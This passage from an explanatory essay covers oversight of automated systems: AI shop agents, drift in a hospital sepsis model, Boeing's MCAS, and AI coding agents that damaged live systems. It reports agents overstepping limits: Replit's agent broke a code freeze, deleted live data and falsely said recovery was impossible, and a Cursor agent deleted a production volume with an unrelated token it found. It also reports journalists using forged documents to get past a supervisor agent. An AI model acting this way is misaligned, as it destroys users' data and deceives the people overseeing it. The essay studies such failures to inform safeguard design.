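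A second AI agent was less useful as a supervisor. Anthropic gave Claudius a "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to keep it to its targets. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits went up. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite Seymour. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to make everything free, then used forged board documents to get past the supervisor too.

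Forged documents would not have bypassed a price floor in the checkout software, which could refuse any sale below the recorded cost. Shops sometimes have good reason to sell at a loss, such as clearing food that is about to expire, and a person could approve those sales. The floor would depend on accurate costs, and it would not stop Claudius from buying cubes that nobody wanted. Preventing that would require a separate cap on how much the shop could spend on stock before selling what it already held.

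## A hospital sepsis model switched off in 2020, and how drift is measured

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital noticed within weeks that a prediction model was sending them too many alerts, whereas Zillow had waited months for the sale prices that showed its forecasts were wrong. The hospital's model searched patients' records for signs of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, soon after the first COVID-19 patients arrived.

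### The alerts of spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model is a product of Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the version that Michigan used. It added up weighted items from a patient's record to produce a new score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes. The score represented the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and a score of 6 triggered an alert. The hospital's operations committee had chosen that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. The model could not order tests or drugs, so a false alert mainly took up staff time and attention.

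Nurses noticed the problem first. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, said the alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh headed the committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reported that the committee used its authority to switch the model off. The committee paused the model between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

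Neither publication describes a replacement for the alerts. Clinicians presumably relied on their own observations, vital signs and blood tests, as they had before the model existed. The hospital kept calculating the scores in the background, so Kamran and colleagues could analyse those produced through December 2020.

Other hospitals had the same surge. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

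| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43 percent more alerts. They had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients, but that alone cannot explain the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have amounted to only 14 percent of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as if they were.

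Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts "spurious" and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because a fever was now more likely to come from a virus. The explanation is plausible, but they give no count of false alerts, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Singh is also an author of both publications and of the two accuracy studies at Michigan, so most of the evidence comes from people close to the decision. The pause was still reasonable, because nurses could not respond to so many alerts and hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis.

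### Accuracy before the pandemic

The model had performed poorly even before COVID-19. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from federal criteria, using diagnosis codes and signs of organ failure, and checked whether the score had reached 6 beforehand. Their totals give the following breakdown:

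| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would give 0.5. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

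Doctors had already recognized many of the cases that the model caught. Over the ten and a half months of the study, it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about four a week. Roughly 150 patients a week had scores that reached 6. Finding the four is a real benefit if staff respond to the alerts, but they would have to check about 38 patients to find each one.

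Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to "cast a wide net", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold of 6 was the one Michigan used, and a higher one would reduce false alerts but miss more cases. Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in sepsis deaths, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A weak model can still help if its alerts lead staff to check on patients sooner.

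The first version did little better in two county emergency departments in 2023, where it detected 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

Drift monitoring compares a model's present performance with a reference period, so it can miss a model that was weak from the start. A monitor started at Michigan in 2019 would have used an AUC of 0.63 as its baseline and raised no alarm while performance stayed at that level. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own patients before monitoring it for drift.

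### Inputs and alert rates

The fastest check compares the model's current inputs with those from the reference period. A hospital might track the share of patients with a fever, the average pulse and the number of missing blood tests. This works well for finding technical faults. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate. The hospital had switched to new records software that stored the same measurements slightly differently, and researchers fixed the problem by adjusting the inputs.

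The next check is how often the model raises an alert. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent for nine weeks, up to and including the week of the first COVID-19 case. It then rose to 10.6 percent and 15.2 percent in the next two weeks. A weekly report with a limit of 12 percent would have triggered an alarm about three weeks after the first case. That is only slightly before Michigan's pause, so the nurses were nearly as fast as the report would have been. A limit of 10 percent would have triggered the alarm a week earlier but caused more false alarms.

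A hospital should track the share of patients who trigger alerts as well as the number of alerts. A week after the first case, the 24 hospitals had 911 alerts a day, which was normal because patient numbers had fallen while the share triggering alerts had risen.

### The population stability index

An average can stay the same while the distribution around it changes. To detect such changes, analysts often divide a score or an input into bands and calculate the population stability index (PSI). If pᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period and qᵢ is the share now, then

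PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a fall in one band cannot cancel out a rise in another. Suppose that a model's scores fall into three bands:

| Band | Reference share | Live share | Difference | ln(live ÷ reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
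| PSI | | | | | 0.241 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 sets off an alarm. The index here is about 0.24, just too low to set off the alarm, even though the share of patients in the top band has doubled. If scores in that band trigger alerts, staff have twice as many to handle.

The index also depends on the choice of bands. Merging the low and middle bands lowers it to about 0.20 for the same patients. In the 24 hospitals, the index three weeks after the first case is about 0.10 when calculated with two bands, one for patients with an alert and one for patients without. More bands could only raise that figure, but a hospital that relied on the two-band version would have missed a change that its nurses found unmanageable. A direct limit on the alert rate would have been more useful.

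Small samples cause the opposite problem. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the index still averages about

(number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of patients).

With ten bands and 1,000 patients, this is 0.009. With 50 patients it is 0.18, and chance alone will push the index past 0.25 roughly one week in five. Monitoring more inputs also produces more false alarms. If a hospital tracks 50 unrelated inputs and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per week, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Staff may start to dismiss the alarms, as traders did with the pop-ups at Citigroup.

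### Calibration and late outcomes

Neither inputs nor alert rates reveal pure concept drift. Suppose 200 patients a week have a fever and a fast pulse, and the model gives each a 20 percent chance of sepsis. About 40 of them develop it. A new virus then replaces some of the other causes of fever, so there are still 200 such patients but only 15 develop sepsis. The inputs and scores are unchanged, so the PSI is zero.

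A calibration check would detect the change because it compares predicted risk with what happened. The model predicted 40 cases and there were 15. Staff should make this comparison separately for each range of scores, since a model can predict the right total while predicting too many cases among feverish patients and too few among the rest.

Checking a model's calibration requires known outcomes, which take time to collect in a hospital. Kamran and colleagues found that the median stay was 268 hours, or about 11 days, for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for other patients. Hospitals usually finish assigning diagnosis codes only after a patient leaves, so three weeks into the pandemic, Michigan would have had complete results for few of its COVID-19 patients with sepsis.

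Early results are also biased because patients without sepsis go home sooner. If analysts look only at patients who have already left, sepsis seems rarer than it is, and the model appears to overestimate risk even when nothing has changed. They can avoid this by grouping patients by week of admission and following each group for the same period, perhaps 30 days, before comparing the groups.

### Alerts that change the outcome

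When an alert leads doctors to prevent sepsis, the records can make it look like a false alarm. Suppose that the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give antibiotics and prevent 10 of those cases. The records then show sepsis after only 10% of alerts, instead of 20%, so the model appears less accurate. If Epic or the hospital retrained the model on these records, it could learn to rate patients like the 10 who avoided sepsis as low risk.

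Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who orders a blood culture or antibiotics already suspects an infection. If the model uses those orders as inputs, its score rises after the doctor has recognized the problem. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020:

| Scores included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
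|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before those criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before doctors had begun to act, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may be because less data is available early in a stay. But an early warning is useful only if it comes before treatment, so the last row matters most to a hospital deciding whether to keep the alerts.

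A hospital can measure the model's accuracy without interference from the alerts by calculating scores but not showing them to staff. Michigan's earlier validation came close to this because the model generated alerts on only two units. But once a model appears to save lives, doctors will be reluctant to withhold its warnings about some patients to get a cleaner measurement.

### From an alarm to a decision

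A drift alarm shows that something has changed, which may or may not be harmful. Usually, a named person first reviews the alarm by a set deadline. The reviewer can quickly check for a broken data feed or a recent software update. Doctors can then read the records of 100 recently flagged patients to see how many had sepsis, without waiting for diagnosis codes. If 12 in 100 used to have sepsis and now only 3 do, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

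While the reviewers investigate, the hospital can restrict the model by raising the alert threshold, showing alerts only on wards where they remain accurate, or sending them to a small team instead of every nurse. Under each restriction the hospital will miss some patients, so the reviewers should estimate how many before they choose.

Shutdown makes sense if the alerts mislead staff or take more time than they are worth, and if the hospital has another way to find sepsis. At Michigan's pre-pandemic rate, turning off hospital-wide alerts would have risked delaying treatment for about four patients a week. The hospital would have to weigh that risk against the attention nurses could give to other patients. Finlayson and colleagues include temporary deactivation among the responses to an unexpected event such as a new disease, and recommend giving clinicians an easy way to report concerns and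 hear what came of them. Before turning alerts back on, the hospital could run the model silently on current patients to see whether the problem has gone.

The order should be different for a program that acts without a person. A refund program can keep losing money during a review, so its operator should lower the hourly ceiling as soon as an alarm sounds and investigate afterwards.

### Retraining and the FDA's change control plans

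Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a new model with new errors. Epic's first version had fixed weights. In November 2022 the company released a second version that trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Results varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

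Some of the improvement depends on which scores researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they used every score. A hospital that changes its counting method and its model at the same time could easily mistake the effect of one change for that of the other.

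The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers agree on future updates in advance. Its policy is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, which Vecchione lists in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
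- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

The manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Other changes may still need a new application.

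Such a plan gives bounded authority over updates. A hypothetical plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on recent patients if the new version catches at least 80 percent of cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alerts than the old one. It might forbid extending the model to children. Small updates can add up, as ESMA warned trading firms, so each new version should be put through the original model's test and also compared with the previous version.

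The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, and a change control plan covers only changes to the model. Such a plan would not have prevented Michigan's problem, because the patients changed between February and April 2020 while the model stayed the same. Hospitals still need their own monitoring to detect changes in their patients.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

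American bank supervisors take a broader approach. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies describe two kinds of check that closely match the hospital's. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with real results. When the gap between them persistently exceeds the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also mentions overlays, like those Zillow's managers allegedly added to its offers. A bank that uses overlays should monitor the corrected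 output too.

The agencies also recommend validating models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, they say it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. Both recommendations would have been useful at Michigan. Another recommendation is "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

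The agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They exclude generative AI and AI agents, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for them.

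## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control system and a limit that reset

The sepsis model at Michigan could only raise alerts, so a doctor or nurse always decided how to respond. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the tail each time, but the software could start again five seconds after a pilot corrected the movement.

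A false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. The most detailed accounts are *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety investigators (KNKT), and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

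### What MCAS controlled

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one test maneuver, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require a smooth change in force. Boeing added MCAS to correct this.

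MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. Pilots make quicker changes with the elevators, hinged panels that they move by pushing or pulling the column. The stabilizer can travel about 17 degrees, and a cockpit scale shows its position in units of one degree, with zero being fully nose-down. Lion Air 610 took off with the stabilizer at 6.6 units.

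In flight control, a system's authority is how far and how often it may move a control surface. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were up, and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Pilots had two ways to stop MCAS. Pressing the thumb switches on the control wheel interrupted it and ran the stabilizer's electric motor to move the stabilizer back. A pair of cutout switches between the seats disconnected the motor.

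A third way to stop MCAS, pulling back on the column, was the most instinctive but did not work. On a 737, pulling back normally stops the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS was supposed to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In Boeing's early design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only at high speed, in conditions that airline passengers would rarely experience. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, the leaders of the MAX program approved a version that could act at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. A stabilizer is less effective at lower speeds, so it has to move further to have the same effect.

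The change raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 units, about four times as much. Starting from Lion Air's takeoff setting of 6.6 units, the stabilizer would reach its nose-down end after 11 uncorrected movements at the old limit, but during the third at the new one.

A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the older 737 to qualify on the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification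 and training impact".

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found in its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. In a passage the committee quotes, the panel concluded that the certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of key details, including MCAS's "limits of authority".

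Some Boeing employees asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger it. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety problem. A colleague did not think so, but noted that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". This later happened on both flights.

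### A limit that started again

Boeing's cap applied to each activation. MCAS reset when a pilot used the thumb switches. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabilizer again, up to the full cap. KNKT explains that Boeing assumed pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to balance each time.

The stabilizer's position therefore depended on two running totals:

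position = starting position − total MCAS movement + total pilot correction

The cap limited each MCAS movement but not the total. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 6 units, MCAS moves it down 2.5 units each time, and the pilot corrects only 1 unit before letting go. The stabilizer loses 1.5 units per cycle, and the fourth activation takes it to zero. Under the earlier cap of 0.6 units, a 1-unit correction would more than cancel each movement.

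The Lion Air flight recorder shows how much movement the cap allowed. In the five and a quarter minutes from 6:25:27 a.m., MCAS activated 21 times, for a total of about 96 seconds. It moved the stabilizer at about 0.25 units a second, so

96 seconds × 0.25 units a second = 24 units.

That is more than the stabilizer's entire range of 17.1 units. The stabilizer stayed mostly between 5 and 6 units because the captain kept trimming it back. His switches moved it more slowly than MCAS did, at roughly 0.2 units a second, so he had to press for five seconds to undo four seconds of MCAS.

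At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods than the captain had, and the stabilizer trim setting began to fall from 5.4 units.

| Start of nose-down trim | Duration | Position reached | Pull on the column | First officer's trim in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | not stated | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds | 5 seconds |
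| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

None of these four movements exceeded 2.5 units, but together they lowered the stabilizer setting by 5.1 units in 47 seconds, even after the first officer's corrections. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated once more at 6:31:53, and the recording ended a second later.

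Like the cap, Boeing's safety analysis addressed single MCAS inputs but not their cumulative effect. According to KNKT findings reproduced by the aviation site AirInsight, the analysis concluded that a pilot could control each input with the column alone and then trim away the remaining force. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only about 0.75 units. The simulator tests never included a failure that reached the full 2.5 units, or a series of such failures.

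Boeing also had evidence that three seconds was optimistic. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited the test in internal documents but did not share it with the FAA. The test involved one pilot in one scenario, and Boeing recorded about four seconds as typical, but a system that depends on a prompt human response also has to be safe when the response is slow.

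### What the Lion Air crews saw

The left sensor on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees too high from the takeoff roll onward. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. The displays then warned that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The sensor error caused all of these warnings, but none of them identified it as the cause.

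The flight crew responded to the warnings they had by asking air traffic control for their altitude and speed, and the captain told the first officer to run the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer needed more than a minute to find it and was still reading it as MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a diagnosis that would have led them to the cutout switches. The manual did not mention MCAS, and a 737's trim wheels often turn by themselves in normal flight because another function adjusts the trim as speed changes. KNKT thought pilots might mistake MCAS for this normal adjustment.

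The aircraft's previous crew had faced the same fault the night before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. They used the cutout switches, regained control and completed the flight with the control column still shaking. According to FlightGlobal's report on KNKT's findings, it may have helped that they knew an engineer had just replaced the sensor. After landing they reported some malfunctions but left out the shaking column and their use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn that the switches had solved the problem.

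The first MCAS movement on flight 610 began at 6:22:33, so the crew had a little over nine minutes to use a working stop that was within reach. Like Knight's engineers, they spent their time searching for a cause while the fault continued. The search was harder in the cockpit because the captain had to correct the trim about every 15 seconds.

### The state that the switches left on Ethiopian 302

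Pilots knew more about MCAS by March 2019. Boeing's first bulletin after the Lion Air crash described the symptoms without naming the system, but a message to airlines on November 10, 2018 named it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches.

Either switch cut the power to the stabilizer motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, because both used that motor. The stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it, at a little over 2 units, and the pilots could then move it only by hand, using a wheel beside the seat.

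That was difficult because of the forces on the tail. To keep the nose up, the pilots had to pull hard on the column, and the raised elevators added to the load on the mechanism that the wheel had to turn. The load also grew with speed. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew had left the engines at their takeoff setting. Over about two and a half minutes, the aircraft accelerated from 305 knots to beyond its limit of 340. Air pressure on a surface rises with the square of speed, so at 340 knots the load was higher by a factor of roughly

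(340 ÷ 305)² ≈ 1.24,

or 24 percent. Pilots can make the wheel easier to turn by briefly relaxing their pull on the column, but the nose then drops, and this crew had little height to spare.

Near the end, the pilots briefly pressed the electric trim switches twice, and the stabilizer moved from 2.1 to 2.3 units. The switches could not have moved it with the motor disconnected, so the pilots had evidently restored power to the motor. About five seconds after the second press, the automatic trim pushed the nose down again, consistent with its five-second reset delay.

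Restoring the power made sense, since only the motor was likely to move the stabilizer. But the pilots could not regain electric trim without also reconnecting MCAS. They needed to hold the thumb switches down, which would have kept MCAS interrupted while the stabilizer moved. At the Lion Air captain's rate of 0.2 units a second, returning from 2.1 to 5 units would have taken about 15 seconds of continuous pressing.

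The safest sequence was to use the electric trim to bring the aircraft back into balance and then use the cutout switches. Like the chemical plant in Perez's example, the aircraft needed an orderly shutdown, because the switches left the trim wherever the fault had moved it. The order would have mattered much less with a switch that disconnected only the automatic trim, because the pilots could have stopped MCAS first and then used the motor to correct the trim.

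### The redesign

After the second crash, aviation authorities grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In its review of the repairs, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated commands after a reset as its second.

Boeing announced three changes to MCAS. It now activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and a pilot can always overcome its movement with the column. Boeing had used similar safeguards when it first installed MCAS on a military refueling tanker, the KC-46, which had more protection than the MAX originally did.

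| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first certified | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | One | Repeated, five seconds after each pilot correction | One per event |
| Pulling back on the column | Turns MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS | Can overcome its largest movement |

The sensor comparison would probably have prevented the Lion Air accident by itself. The two readings differed by 21 degrees before the aircraft left the ground, so MCAS would have stayed off. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off is a good fallback whenever they disagree, because it is for rare maneuvers and pilots can fly without it.

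The other changes protect the aircraft if both sensors are wrong in the same way. On the Lion Air flight, the first MCAS activation moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. Under the one-activation rule, the captain could have trimmed that back once, and MCAS would not have moved it again. The limit on total movement no longer depends on how thoroughly a pilot corrects each activation.

The third change covers a pilot who does not trim at all. The international panel thought a closer FAA review would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. A cap in degrees does not show this, because the effect of 2.5 degrees depends on the aircraft's speed and starting trim. Boeing's new limit is defined by the force the pilot has available to oppose the stabilizer.

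### Disagreement about the causes

Investigators agree that MCAS pushed both aircraft down, but disagree about how much weight to give everything else.

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Several concern Boeing's design and its assumptions about pilots. Others concern the sensor, a replacement part that was already miscalibrated when an engineer in Denpasar installed it. He lacked the recommended test equipment, used an approved alternative and did not record the readings. He later gave investigators photographs he said he had taken after the installation, but the clock in one showed a time before the part had arrived.

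A missing warning also contributed. Boeing intended every MAX to display an alert when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled the repair for 2020. The alert would have shown the crew on the flight from Denpasar what to report and directed the engineers in Jakarta to the faulty part, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

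KNKT also criticized the pilots. Its findings, as reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, include weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in the crew's training. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, an article for Cranfield University, described Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. The House committee's staff blamed Boeing and weak FAA oversight, but they had also set out to investigate Boeing and the FAA.

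The dispute over the Ethiopian crash was sharper. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading. The bureau left out comments from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had taken part in the investigation. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. A month later, the NTSB (2023) added objections to several findings, having already complained that the report paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators also published separate comments.

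John Lauber, a former member of the American board, said that more work was needed to understand why the crew "failed to take meaningful action", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. His view is reasonable, because the thrust setting made the aircraft harder to recover, and better training might help a crew handle a future fault unrelated to MCAS.

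The design still deserves the most weight. The two sensors failed under different circumstances, one after a bad repair and the other just after takeoff, and the crews worked for different airlines in different countries. In both accidents, MCAS relied on a single sensor and its limit reset. Three crews faced the fault, and only the one from Denpasar landed. That flight shows that recovery was possible, but it doesn't justify relying on recovery when comparing readings from two sensors on the same plane could have kept MCAS from activating.

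## AI agents that damaged live systems, 2025 and 2026

Unlike MCAS, which could move only one part of an aircraft, an AI agent that writes software or sorts email can do whatever its credentials allow, often far more than its task requires. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted two companies' databases and began clearing a researcher's inbox, and an agent may have caused an outage at Amazon. The public accounts come from customers, vendors and journalists rather than investigators with complete records, so several details remain unverified.

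Software teams usually keep their production system, which serves real customers, separate from the development and staging systems where they test changes. Both of the agents that deleted databases were supposed to be working in development or staging.

### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

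The agent could change or delete those records while it worked on the app's code, because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two.

Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system, but he could do so only in writing. The agent's instruction file included the line "No more changes without explicit permission", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*. Lemkin says he also gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that erased the live data. It later wrote that this had taken seconds, but no published log confirms this. Lemkin found out afterwards, too late to stop it.

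The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the feature and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). On July 20 he tried to impose another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

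Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Nobody outside the two companies has checked why it happened. When Lemkin asked the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries returned nothing. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are weak evidence of the cause.

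### The PocketOS token, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, 2026, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, for a routine task confined to the staging system. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It needed access to Railway to do this, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services and did not know that Railway would also accept it for deleting volumes.

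The agent sent one command to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

The agent had been given written rules against destructive actions, both by Cursor and in PocketOS's project files. The rule it later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them, but does not mention storage volumes. A careful engineer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered volumes too, but a written list of forbidden actions can easily omit a dangerous one.

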